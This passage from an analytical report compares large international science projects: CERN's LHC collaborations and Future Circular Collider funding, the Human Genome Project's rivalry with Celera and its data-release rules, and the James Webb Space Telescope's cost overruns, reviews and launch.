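But the treaty did not make the budget stable. Members cut it in 1996, only two years after approving the LHC, and the largest contributor threatened to leave. Annual votes also do not necessarily lead to cancellation, since the James Webb Space Telescope, which Congress also funded year by year, survived a much larger proportional increase in cost.

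The difference in cost probably mattered at least as much. CERN already had a tunnel, injectors and an experienced staff, while the SSC needed a new laboratory as well as a new ring. Maiani thinks the Department of Energy's big mistake was not building the SSC at Fermilab. The LHC also benefited directly from the SSC's failure, which brought it American money and left it without a competitor. A treaty budget can sustain a project through an overrun the size of the LHC's, but it is much less clear whether it could have sustained a project whose cost grew by several billion dollars.

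### How the detector collaborations work

Like ALICE, the other detector collaborations consist mostly of people from outside CERN. Schopper counted about 11,000 outside users in 2015, compared with roughly 100 research physicists on CERN's staff of 2,300. ATLAS and CMS each have several thousand members.

A collaboration begins when a group of physicists proposes a detector to CERN. The teams behind ATLAS and CMS submitted letters of intent in 1992 and technical proposals in 1994. If CERN accepts the proposal, the national funding agencies sign a memorandum of understanding, in which they promise mostly equipment. An institute might build one layer of the detector and then send people to install and maintain it. The agencies also pay into a smaller common fund for parts that everyone needs.

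The collaboration's leader, the spokesperson, has little formal power to enforce these non-binding promises. Universities employ the physicists and national agencies control their grants, so the spokesperson cannot dismiss anyone or move money between countries. The institutes elect the spokesperson through a board that represents them all, and they try to make important decisions by consensus. An institute that fails to deliver has to answer to the colleagues it is delaying and to its own funding agency, which regularly meets the other agencies at CERN.

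Members also have a strong reason to keep their promises, because they can get the data only by helping to build and run the detector. They share credit widely. When Schopper suggested during the LEP years that only the people who had worked on an analysis should sign its paper, the collaborations refused. Sharing credit this way makes it hard for outsiders to tell who did what, but it rewards an engineer or student who spent years on cabling as well as the person who made the final plot.

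CERN also pays for some deliberate duplication. ATLAS and CMS look for the same particles with different magnets and technology, so each can check the other's results. "The goal is that at least one of them works," said Bill Willis, who led the American ATLAS team. Having two detectors gives their builders some protection against failure that the accelerator's builders lack, since there is only one LHC. Both collaborations also postponed some components until after the start-up, but a collider cannot run with a gap in its ring of magnets.

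In-kind contributions can work for accelerators too. *Particle Physics in International Collaboration* gives the example of HERA, a collider that Germany built in Hamburg between 1984 and 1992. Germany announced that it would go ahead and invited others to supply parts. Italy made 3 km of superconducting magnets, which Maiani says the Italian firms delivered on time. CERN adopted a similar approach for non-members' contributions to the LHC, but its members paid for most of the machine in cash. In both cases one organisation was clearly in charge and had committed to the project before its partners joined.

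### The upgrade and the next collider

CERN shut down the LHC in the summer of 2026 for a major upgrade that should let it produce about ten times as many collisions as the original machine. CERN budgeted about 950 million Swiss francs for the accelerator's components, excluding staff and detectors. The money comes from CERN's normal budget, according to *High Luminosity Large Hadron Collider HL-LHC* (2017). The collider should restart in 2030 and run until 2041. Swissinfo reported in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (May 2026) that a proposed 30% cut in British spending on particle physics threatened one of the experiments planned for the upgraded collider.

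The proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring 91 km in circumference under France and Switzerland. It would first collide electrons with positrons to measure the Higgs boson precisely. A later proton collider could reuse the tunnel, as the LHC reused LEP's. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost of the first machine at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, with slightly more than a third for excavation.

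On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council unanimously adopted a strategy that names the Future Circular Collider (FCC) as the preferred next collider. According to CERN (2026), the council asked the laboratory's managers to develop a funding plan so that it could decide by 2028 whether to approve construction. If it does, construction would start in the early 2030s and experiments in the mid to late 2040s.

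CERN cannot pay for the FCC the way it paid for the LHC. The LHC's budget of 2.6 billion francs was less than three years of CERN's income at the time. Womersley (2024), in *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project*, put CERN's income at roughly 1.4 billion francs a year, so the FCC would cost about eleven years' income. CERN would also lose most of what it saved on the LHC by reusing an existing tunnel, since it would have to dig a new one more than three times as long.

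Swissinfo reported that CERN expected member states to provide half the money for the Large Hadron Collider's proposed successor and hoped for 3 billion euros from the European Union. Private donors, including the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science fund, have pledged 860 million euros, which CERN described as the first private support for one of its flagship projects. Together, these sources would still leave a gap of about 4 billion francs. The plan is far from settled. Physics World, for example, put the member states' share at two-thirds or more.

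Germany, which pays about a fifth of CERN's budget, is again the most important doubter. In 2024 its research ministry called the FCC "not affordable". By May 2026 it supported the project in principle but objected to using the EU's budget. The EU would supply roughly three-quarters of the outside money CERN has identified so far, so the objection could badly damage the project. *Nachfolger des LHC* (WinFuture, October 2026) reported that Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, was still trying to persuade governments that the FCC was worth the money. Russia, which helped to build the LHC, is no longer a possible contributor, because CERN ended cooperation with it after the invasion of Ukraine.

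Some critics want a different machine. The Physics World opinion piece *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky* recommends alternatives costing at most a few billion euros. Karl Jakobs, who coordinated the European strategy, told Physics Today that the alternatives were scientifically inferior. CERN's fallback is a reduced FCC with two collision points instead of four and no programme to study the top quark, the heaviest known particle. This would cut the cost by only about 15%, because the tunnel would be just as long.

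People who live above the route have other objections. A group of Swiss and French associations led by Noé21 opposes the electricity the project would use, the carbon it would emit and the removal of 8 million cubic metres of rock and soil. CERN answers that it could reuse much of the material and that better technology would keep electricity use close to the LHC's. The flooding of LEP's tunnel justifies some caution about the digging, although a technical study completed in 2025 found nothing that would prevent construction.

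China, CERN's main rival, has put its plans for a similar machine on hold. Chinese physicists had designed the Circular Electron Positron Collider and hoped to finish it before 2040, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences left it out of the country's plan for 2026 to 2030. Fabiola Gianotti, then head of CERN, told the Taipei Times (2025) that the academy had chosen a smaller, lower-energy collider instead. Wang Yifang, who leads the Chinese project, said in CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) that his team would submit it again in 2030, or try to join the FCC if CERN had approved it by then.

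Chinese participation could help close CERN's funding gap, but so far only China's physicists have offered it. Wang told Physics Today in June 2026 that they were still trying to win their government's support. Timing is also a problem for the FCC's supporters, because CERN needs commitments from non-members before its decision in 2028, while Wang's offer to give up the Chinese collider depends on CERN approving the FCC first.

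## The Human Genome Project and its private competitor, 1988 to 2003

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters (A, C, G and T) of human DNA, whose order determines which proteins the body can make. The US National Research Council and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment both recommended the project in 1988. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, and the Department of Energy officially began it in 1990. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of how the project shared its data, reports that they planned to spend about 200 million dollars a year and finish in 2005.

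Unlike CERN, the project had no shared machine to build, which is why it could manage without a treaty or a common budget.

### Dividing up the genome

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only about 500 letters at a time, so laboratories had to read the genome in millions of fragments and work out how they fitted together. The public project did this clone by clone. Scientists first mapped landmarks along the chromosomes, the long DNA molecules that make up the genome. They then cut human DNA into pieces of 100,000 to 200,000 letters and put each piece into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The landmarks showed where each piece belonged. A centre could take one piece, or a whole chromosome, and read it without waiting for other centres.

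About twenty centres in six countries eventually took part. Birney (2021), in *The International Human Genome Project*, gives both practical and principled reasons for making the project international. The task looked almost impossibly large in the mid-1980s, and scientists who shared their technical advances could make a stronger case to funders at home. China joined last, in 1999, and was the only developing country in the consortium, according to *The international Human Genome Project (HGP) and China's contribution*.

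The countries contributed unequally. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. The Trust became involved partly to keep the genome out of private hands. In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, offered to pay John Sulston and Robert Waterston to sequence the human genome for a private firm. Sulston, who was British, and Waterston, an American, were already sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm. The Trust agreed instead to fund Sulston's human work at a new laboratory near Cambridge, the Sanger Centre.

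When the work was divided, a centre could claim an attractive stretch of DNA and then fail to read it. Each centre therefore announced its plans on a shared website, using agreed landmarks to mark the boundaries. From 1997, a centre could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before. At annual meetings, the centres compared what they had promised with what they had delivered. They also agreed to exchange raw data to check each other's work for errors, and set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

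### The Bermuda principles

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust brought about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, 99% of which was still unread. Sulston and Waterston proposed that every large centre release its data daily, before publishing a paper or even checking the sequence thoroughly. Under the resulting Bermuda principles, a centre would put any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters on its website, preferably within a day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. The 1997 meeting raised the threshold to 2,000 letters.

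Sulston and Waterston had worked this way on the worm genome, where daily release helped laboratories find errors and avoid duplicating work. But one participant said many people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see their mistakes. Maynard Olson, a leading gene mapper, boycotted the meeting and later argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. The official reports recorded unanimous support, but Olson doubted that there had been a majority.

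The principles also made it harder to patent genes. In 1991 NIH had applied to patent hundreds of gene fragments that Craig Venter, one of its scientists, had sequenced without knowing what most of the genes did. The US patent office rejected the applications and NIH later dropped them, but several companies were filing similar ones. Since nobody can patent what is already public, releasing a raw sequence overnight largely ruled out claims of this kind.

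A scientist who later discovered what a gene did could still seek a patent on a use of it, and the project's own laboratories obtained many patents. US law gave researchers the right to patent inventions they made with public money, so NIH could discourage patents on raw sequence but not easily ban them. The principles threatened other countries' patents more than American ones, because an American inventor could apply up to a year after publication, while many other countries allowed no such delay.

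This difference caused a dispute with Germany. The German research ministry let its scientists keep new data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of German companies three months to examine it before anyone else. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led NIH's genome programme, and his counterpart at the Department of Energy wrote to warn the ministry that Germany would not really be part of the project if it kept these restrictions. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could release his data immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing centres. It later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

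Japan received a milder letter in 1998 because its science agency held finished sequences for about three months before releasing them. Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led the sequencing there, was already releasing his unfinished data, and the agency let him follow the principles but never formally adopted them. France's national sequencing centre followed the principles for its own human sequencing but could not promise to do so in joint projects with other laboratories. Some centres that accepted the principles still released data only every three months in 1997 because of technical problems.

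NIH and the Wellcome Trust could put this much pressure on other governments because they paid for most of the work. Under CERN's original rule of one vote per state, the other members could have outvoted two that paid 90% of the budget. The genome project's smaller members had no such protection, and if a country left, the large centres could sequence its share of the genome.

The principles made it harder for a centre to free-ride by using everybody else's data while withholding its own. Waterston recalled that a centre's data did not count towards the project until it released them. But the principles also meant that nobody could stop a country that paid nothing from using the results. In 1989 James Watson, then head of the American project, had threatened to make databases harder for Japan to use because he thought its government was spending too little on genome research. Nobody could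 make that threat once the data were public. Germany had risked losing its place in the project, but it would still have had access to the genome.

### Celera's challenge

In May 1998 Venter announced that he and Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made sequencing machines, were starting a company to sequence the human genome within three years, much more cheaply than the public project. The company, later named Celera Genomics, would sell subscriptions to its database, patent a limited number of genes, and release data every three months. Public scientists objected that quarterly releases were much slower than the Bermuda principles required. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

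Celera skipped the map and used whole-genome shotgun sequencing. It broke the entire genome into random fragments, read their ends and relied on computers to join the fragments where they overlapped. The method had worked for bacteria, but more than half of the human genome consists of repeated sequences, which make the fragments much harder to assemble.

If the same 6,000-letter sequence occurs in two distant parts of the genome, a 500-letter fragment from the middle of one copy also matches the other. The computer could then join the DNA before the first copy to the DNA after the second and leave out everything in between. The public project largely avoided this mistake because it already knew the position of the larger piece of DNA that each fragment came from, so it could confuse only repeats within the same piece.

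Celera solved this problem by reading both ends of longer fragments whose approximate length it knew. If the two ends of a 10,000-letter fragment fell on either side of a 6,000-letter repeat, they showed which DNA belonged on each side. The company used fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters, so the longest could span much larger repeats. The public project's scientists had considered and rejected the whole-genome method, mainly because they thought it would leave more gaps and errors. Their own method also suited a consortium better, since it gave each centre a separate region to work on.

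The announcement threatened the public project's funding. Venter suggested that the public scientists sequence the mouse instead. In June 1998 a US House committee held a hearing on whether the private effort made the federal one redundant. Collins argued that Celera's shareholders could at any time stop it from giving data away, and that only the public project was committed to closing all the gaps in the sequence. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that daily data release became much more important to the case for the project once it had a private rival, although many of its scientists had originally disliked the idea. ITER now also has private competitors promising faster results.

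The consortium was less united than it looked. In 1998 the Department of Energy considered working with Celera, but the idea collapsed when the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out. The Trust also increased its funding. By 1999 the consortium had concentrated most of the sequencing in five large centres, four American and one British, and moved its target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003. It also decided to produce a rough draft first and bought the same new machines as Celera. Between June 1999 and early 2000 its output rose about eightfold.

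Celera clearly hastened the draft, but it is harder to say how much it hastened the finished genome. By early 1996, Sulston and Waterston already believed they could finish before 2005, and the public project had been running trials to prepare for large-scale sequencing. The new machines would have sped up the work even without Celera, though the centres might not have bought so many so soon.

In March 2000 President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair issued a joint statement supporting the rapid release of raw genome data. Investors mistook it for an attack on all gene patents, and biotechnology shares fell sharply. That June, Collins and Venter appeared with Clinton at the White House to announce that both sides had completed drafts. The public draft covered about 90% of the genome and contained more than 150,000 gaps, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from NHGRI,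 the NIH institute that ran the American programme.

### Was Celera's genome independent?

Both sides published their drafts in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Celera had generated more than 27 million fragments in nine months, enough to read each letter about five times on average. Its paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reports that the company also cut the public sequence into 550-letter segments, about as long as its own fragments, and combined them with its data before assembling the genome.

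Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, who ran one of the largest American centres, criticised this in a 2002 paper. They argued that segments cut from an already assembled sequence, unlike random fragments, overlap in a regular way, so a computer can easily put them back in order and reconstruct the public project's work. If so, Celera had neither produced an independent genome nor shown that its method worked. Two weeks later, Celera's scientists disputed the simulations behind the criticism, as Maher reported in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*.

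Sorin Istrail and colleagues offered better evidence for Celera in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004). They compared an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own fragments with the public sequence, which was nearly complete by 2004. Holding reported in *Celera defends human sequence* (2004) that the paper did little to impress a critic from the public project.

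The 2004 paper shows that Celera could assemble a genome from its own data, but the genome it published in 2001 depended partly on the public project's data. Comparing the two projects' costs directly is therefore misleading. Celera started eight years later, with better machines, and could download the public project's results for free every night. The public project could not use Celera's data in the same way.

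### Genes under Celera's control

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, by the economist Heidi Williams (2010), used Celera's temporary control over some genes to study whether restricting access to the sequence had slowed later research. Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of known human genes, that Celera had sequenced by 2001 but the public project had not. Anyone could view the data on Celera's website after agreeing not to redistribute it. Academics could use it for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes needed a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between 5 and 15 million dollars a year for access to the database. Celera's control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

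Williams first compared the Celera genes with 2,851 others that became public in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison exaggerates Celera's effect because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, and scientists had published more about the comparison genes before 2001. When Williams adjusted for those earlier publications, the estimated reductions in later research and diagnostic tests were mostly between 20% and 30%.

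Williams then followed the same genes over time. Publications on a Celera gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. This is probably her fairest comparison, because earlier publications did not predict which genes would become public later. The number of new papers on the two groups soon became similar. But for years afterward, scientists had found possible links to diseases or other traits for fewer of the genes in the 2003 group.

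The restrictions affected academic research even though academics could use the data for free. Williams suggests that some were unsure what Celera's terms allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

Some researchers may have worked on other genes, in which case these figures overstate the total loss. Williams also did not estimate whether Celera did more good than harm. Its restrictions affected about 6% of genes for up to two years, whereas any acceleration of the public project also made the other 94% available sooner. Her results are good evidence that open data led to more research than Celera's licences did, but not that science would have been better off without Celera.

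### Cost and completion

The official figure usually given for the project's cost is about 2.7 billion dollars in 1991 prices, compared with an original estimate of 3 billion. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* describes this as the cost to NIH, but it probably includes the Department of Energy's spending. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to about 2.8 billion dollars for NIH and 1.0 billion for the department between 1988 and 2003, without adjusting for inflation. In 1991 prices, NIH's share alone would be well under 2.7 billion.

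The American total excludes what Britain and the other countries spent, as well as a small amount for construction. Human sequencing accounted for only a small fraction of the total, according to the Department of Energy. The money also paid for new sequencing technology, computer methods, studies of disease, and work on mice, flies, worms, yeast and bacteria. The two agencies set aside 3% to 5% of their budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions.

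The consortium announced in April 2003 that it had finished, about two years early. The early finish explains most of the saving, because the agencies kept roughly to the planned budget of 200 million dollars a year. At that rate, 13 years of work would have cost 2.6 billion dollars, almost exactly what they spent.

The Human Genome Project finished early partly because it left most of the sequencing until late. It spent its first years making maps and improving the technology, and full-scale sequencing began only in March 1999. By then machines were faster and each letter of DNA cost much less to read. The centres could also replace their machines mid-project, which is much harder with the main components of a collider or fusion reactor.

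The consortium's definition of "finished" also helped, because it required reading only what the technology of the time could read. The 2003 sequence covered 92% of the genome with fewer than 400 gaps, and researchers could use it despite the missing parts. Most of the missing 8% was too repetitive for the technology to read. Some of it lay around the centromeres, the narrow regions where the two copies of a chromosome stay joined before a cell divides.

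A later consortium, Telomere-to-Telomere, read the missing parts in 2022 with machines that read much longer stretches of DNA at once. Its paper, *The complete sequence of a human genome*, gives the full length as 3.055 billion letters. The sequence has no gaps in chromosomes 1 to 22 or the X chromosome. It lacks a Y chromosome because the cells it came from had none, and scientists completed the Y sequence in 2023.

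## The James Webb Space Telescope: near-cancellation, review and launch, 1996 to 2022

The James Webb Space Telescope had to work the first time, unlike the Human Genome Project, which could release an incomplete genome and leave the difficult parts for later. NASA had sent astronauts to repair the Hubble Space Telescope, but it had no way to send them to Webb, which operates about 1.5 million km from Earth.

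Webb is Hubble's successor. It observes infrared light, which lets astronomers see extremely distant galaxies and study planets around other stars. A warm telescope would give off infrared light of its own, so Webb has to stay very cold. A sunshield of five thin layers, the size of a tennis court, blocks the Sun's heat. The sunshield and the 6.5-metre mirror were too wide for any rocket, so engineers designed them to fold for launch and unfold in space.

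### How the partners divided the work

NASA led the project from its Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland and paid for most of it. Its main contractor, Northrop Grumman, built the spacecraft, the sunshield and the structure that holds the mirrors. The main camera, NIRCam, was also American. The European Space Agency (ESA) supplied an Ariane 5 rocket and NIRSpec, an instrument that splits infrared light into its wavelengths. European institutes and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory shared the work on another instrument, MIRI. Canada supplied the sensor that keeps the telescope pointed steadily and an instrument called NIRISS. The partners did not pay one another for these contributions.

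Some instruments depended on parts from both sides of the Atlantic. Goddard made NIRSpec's microshutters, tiny doors that let it study 100 targets at once, and sent them to ESA. MIRI needed an American cooler that ran for about 10 metres through the observatory. Both arrangements caused trouble, according to GAO's 2012 review. ESA's contractor had to reassemble NIRSpec after engineers found cracks in the part that held its optics, and then some of the microshutters failed to close. The cooler's contractor redesigned a leaking valve, but the new one also leaked too much, and a further redesign would not be ready for the first cold test.

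The foreign partners were not noticeably worse than the Americans at delivering on time. By late 2012 the European NIRSpec was about 11 months late, but so was the American NIRCam. Canada delivered its equipment on schedule, but then had to rebuild the motors. The original design of NIRISS had not performed well enough, so Canada had also simplified it, which meant giving up some of the science.

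NASA could work around these delays because it controlled the overall schedule. It ran the first cold test without NIRSpec and NIRCam and did not count NIRISS's science as necessary for mission success.

NASA had much less control over the rocket. Its own specialists would have checked an American launcher and could have stopped the countdown, but their official role for the Ariane 5 was only "advisory". In 2018 an independent review board recommended giving them the same responsibility as for an American launch. NASA agreed with the intent in its response, published with the board's report (NASA, 2018), but left ESA accountable.

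The two sides still had to solve technical problems together. Engineers feared that air trapped in the rocket's nose cone would damage the sunshield when the cone separated. They changed the cone's vents, but GAO reported that on a flight in August 2020 the pressure fell by only about half as much as they wanted. NASA's team then recalculated how much pressure the sunshield could withstand, found that its earlier assumptions had been too cautious, and patched one of the layers.

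### From half a billion dollars to nearly ten billion

The best-known early estimate, about 500 million dollars, dates from concept studies in 1996. It was a target for the cost of building the telescope, in 1996 prices, and planners set it before they had a detailed design. The estimates from 2005 onwards are life-cycle costs, which include five years of operation. They are in nominal dollars and exclude European and Canadian spending.

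| Date of estimate | Cost to NASA, US dollars | Planned launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about 0.5 billion | 2007 |
| 1999 | about 1 billion | 2007 |
| March 2005 | 4.5 billion | 2013 |
| April 2009 (first baseline) | 4.96 billion | June 2014 |
| November 2011 | 8.84 billion | October 2018 |
| June 2018 | 9.66 billion | March 2021 |
| July 2020 | about 9.7 billion | October 2021 |

The earliest cost estimates were never realistic. Hubble, a smaller and much simpler telescope, had cost 4.7 billion dollars in 2010 prices by the time it launched.

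The international partnership contributed to one of the cost increases. GAO attributed about half of the cost growth announced in 2005 to delays, including a year's delay in deciding to use the European rocket and ten months caused by limits on NASA's annual budget. Changes to the telescope's requirements accounted for more than a third.

In 2006 an independent team warned that the project's contingency fund for unforeseen problems was too small. The fund was about 19% of the budget, and the team thought a project this complex needed 25% to 30%. NASA added some money before adopting the project's first baseline, but not enough.

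### The Casani review

In June 2010 Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, asked the agency to commission an outside review. She represented Maryland, where Goddard is based. NASA appointed seven people under John Casani, an engineer who had managed the Voyager, Galileo and Cassini missions. The American Institute of Physics reported that the panel held 66 interviews.

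The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) blamed the overruns on budgeting and management, and called the technical work "commendable and often excellent". It traced the recent trouble to July 2008, when NASA's leaders approved the project for full development. The project's managers had not asked their main contractor for a complete new estimate since 2002. They left known problems out of the budget and assumed that annual spending would fall by 58% by 2011, although projects usually spend more after the stage Webb had reached. The panel concluded that NASA had no chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly 5 billion dollars, although NASA's leaders had thought the chance was 70%.

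NASA's independent cost estimators had produced a figure about half a billion dollars higher than the one its leaders approved. The project rated its own costs "red", the worst grade, seven times over the next nine quarters. Headquarters responded by adding money a little at a time. It took the ratings as evidence that Northrop Grumman was overspending, but costs had grown by about 55% on the work that NASA managed itself and about 45% on Northrop Grumman's.

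The managers had too little money each year, so they postponed work. The panel estimated that postponed work typically cost two to three times as much, because the delay disrupted tasks that depended on it. In 2008, the project put off work worth 50 to 70 million dollars until 2009. At two to three times the original cost, 60 million dollars of postponed work would have added 60 to 120 million to the total. It would also have left less money for the following year's work, so the managers would have had to postpone more.

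The panel praised the technical work, but it concentrated on the period after 2008 and acknowledged that several new technologies had taken longer and cost more than expected before then. The telescope was expensive mainly because it was hard to build, and NASA's managers were at fault for not budgeting for that difficulty.

Casani's panel estimated that NASA could launch in September 2015 at a life-cycle cost of about 6.5 billion dollars, if it received roughly 250 million dollars extra in each of 2011 and 2012. The panel called this a minimum because it had no time for a full estimate. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, accepted the findings and, according to SpaceNews, reorganised the project the same day.

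### The vote to cancel

In July 2011 the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have ended the project, but the full House never voted on it. Astronomers and their professional societies campaigned against cancellation, and Mikulski's subcommittee drafted the Senate's version of the budget, which kept the telescope. In November Congress funded it, subject to the $8 billion cap on development costs.

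Astronomers were somewhat divided. SpaceNews had reported in November 2010 that experts expected the overrun to threaten other observatories, including some in orbit. A September 2011 essay on SpaceRef complained that the press had quickly picked up colleagues' gloomy remarks about the state of space astronomy, and urged readers to remember why they wanted such an ambitious telescope.

It is unclear how much the campaign mattered. Mikulski had strong local reasons to protect the telescope and a large say over NASA's budget, so it might have survived without the campaign. NASA had also spent about $3 billion on it by then, and the panel had found that this money was not wasted.

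There is even less evidence that the foreign partners saved the telescope. Europe and Canada were close to finishing some of their equipment, and MIRI and the Canadian instrument both reached Goddard in mid-2012. Cancellation would have made that work largely useless and might have made other countries more reluctant to rely on NASA. American officials probably considered this, but that is conjecture. Casani's panel defended the telescope mainly for its science and the technology already developed. When a second review board recommended continuing in 2018, its chair, Tom Young, cited the telescope's scientific potential and its "critical role in maintaining U.S. leadership" (NASA, 2018).

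Webb, which had European and Canadian hardware, survived, while the Superconducting Super Collider, which had attracted little foreign money, was cancelled. The two projects differed in too many other ways to conclude that foreign partners explain why only Webb survived.

### The new plan

The plan NASA adopted in 2011 cost 78% more than the 2009 baseline and about $2.3 billion more than the panel's estimate. It moved the launch back by 52 months, to October 2018, and included 13 months of funded spare time. NASA calculated a 66% chance of meeting both the cost and the date.

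GAO doubted that figure. NASA had used a simplified schedule in which one task lasted more than four years, which made it hard to see where a delay would do the most damage. GAO also estimated from Northrop Grumman's actual costs that the 13 months of spare time would cost $204 million, not the $121 million NASA had assumed.

By 2012 the project had 14 months of spare time in its schedule, but GAO expected at most seven to be left for the last three of the five rounds of assembly and testing. Engineers usually find problems in those rounds, when it is also hardest to do other work while fixing them. NASA planned only one independent review of the whole system during this phase, 13 months before launch, when it would already have spent over 90% of the money for assembly and testing.

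The plan worked for several years. Problems then began with the spacecraft and the sunshield, which were assembled late. Before 2011 NASA had repeatedly postponed work on the spacecraft because it seemed less risky than the mirrors and instruments. This probably made the later problems more expensive, because there was little other work left to do while they were being fixed.

### Wrong solvent, loose nuts

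In September 2017 NASA moved the launch from October 2018 to the spring of 2019. In February 2018 GAO warned that another delay was likely and that the project could exceed its cost cap. NASA moved the launch to May 2020 that March, and then in June to 30 March 2021. The Space Review pointed out that the telescope was then further from launch than NASA had believed nine months earlier.

Several of the mistakes were simple. GAO and Young's board described the main ones:

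- In April 2017 a technician applied too much voltage to the sensors that help monitor the spacecraft's fuel and destroyed them. An inspector should have checked the wiring but took the technician's word for it. Replacing the sensors, along with some problems with the sunshield, used up more than a month of spare time.
- In May 2017 engineers found leaking valves in the thrusters. Workers had probably damaged them by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and nobody had asked the manufacturer which one to use. This delayed the project by two months.
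- In October 2017 Northrop Grumman found tears in the sunshield, partly because of a workmanship error. These cost another two months. Unfolding the sunshield for the first time had also taken 30 days longer than planned.
- In April 2018 nuts and other fasteners came loose from the sunshield's cover during a test with loud noise. To stop the bolts from snagging the sunshield, engineers had decided to tighten the nuts only until they were level with the bolt ends, which kept them from locking. NASA allowed five and a half months for repairs.

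The damaged parts cost little compared with paying the staff who had to wait for them. The project was spending an average of $34.7 million a month, mostly on its workforce, so Young's board calculated that the 29-month delay would cost about $1 billion. NASA raised its own estimate by $828 million.

Spaceflight Now's *Webb's launch delayed to 2021* quoted the five causes Young gave reporters: human errors, undetected hardware problems, inexperience with things like the sunshield, too much optimism, and complexity. The board also found that Northrop Grumman had too few qualified people on its later shifts, and that 70% of the remaining work was scheduled for six- or seven-day weeks.

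Some of the management problems had also appeared in 2010. Reports to senior officials made the project's difficulties sound less serious than reports lower down did, and people disagreed about who was in charge. Reviewers of ITER had also complained about unclear authority in 2013. Casani's panel had recommended that Goddard's director run the project and answer to NASA's head of science. NASA gave the director the job but made the position accountable to the agency's administrator instead. Young's board repeated the panel's recommendation eight years later.

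In 2013 NASA also replaced the $56 million bonus it had offered Northrop Grumman for success in orbit with fees that rewarded cost and schedule performance during development. This was a natural response to Casani's findings. But in 2018 Young's board worried that workers under pressure would take risks to save time, and told NASA to put mission success ahead of cost and schedule.

### What the cap and the reviews achieved

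The cap didn't stop the overrun. By 2018 nearly all the hardware had been delivered, so cancelling would have saved less than a billion dollars in development costs. NASA had enough money to keep working while it waited for Congress, which raised the cap to 8.8 billion dollars in February 2019. The American Institute of Physics reported that legislators expressed "profound disappointment" with NASA and its contractors, and SpaceNews reported their warning that the project would have to find savings or be cancelled if there were further problems.

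The cap forced NASA to explain the overrun publicly and Congress to approve it. It may also have made managers more careful, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the bigger budget and the spare time in the schedule that came with it. Life-cycle costs grew by about 9% after 2011, compared with 78% in the previous revision. The simplest explanation is that the 2011 estimate was much more realistic.

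The Casani review persuaded NASA to replace an impossible budget, but it did less to change how NASA managed the project. GAO made 12 recommendations on the telescope between 2012 and 2021, and NASA fully carried out five. GAO closed the other seven as unimplemented, partly because circumstances had changed. NASA's advisers had correctly warned in 2006 and 2008, before Casani's panel existed, that the budget was too low, which suggests that a lack of reviews was not NASA's main problem.

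NASA approved the 2018 schedule without recalculating the combined odds of meeting its cost and launch date. When the project did so in October 2019, on GAO's recommendation, it found only a 12% chance of launching by March 2021. Technical problems and the pandemic delayed the launch to October 2021, but this time the project had enough in reserve to pay for the delay. Northrop Grumman had spent less than expected, partly because it did not receive its full award fee and its staff travelled less. ESA and the rocket's operator then had to investigate unexpected movements during two Ariane launches, which made a further delay likely.

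### What other missions paid

Other astronomy projects bore part of the cost. In 2010 Webb took up about 40% of the budget of NASA's astrophysics division, whose director was also trying to fund a balanced range of missions. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel noted that an adequate reserve for Webb could require $100 million or more in a peak year, enough to support a small mission. GAO concluded in 2012 that the overrun would for years affect NASA's ability to start important science missions.

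Foreign partners also lost out. In 2011 NASA told ESA that it could not commit to several large joint missions on the planned timetable, including LISA, a gravitational-wave observatory, and ESA had to redesign them. Webb was only one of the pressures on NASA's budget, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. Still, a junior partner can receive everything it was promised on one project and lose money or time on the next because the lead agency has overspent.

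### After launch

The Ariane 5 launched Webb on 25 December 2021, seven and a half years after the date in the first baseline. NASA had little control over the European rocket, but it was one of the most successful parts of the mission. It put Webb on such an accurate course that the telescope needed much less fuel for corrections than planned. NASA had hoped for ten years of operation and now expected to have enough fuel for more than 20.

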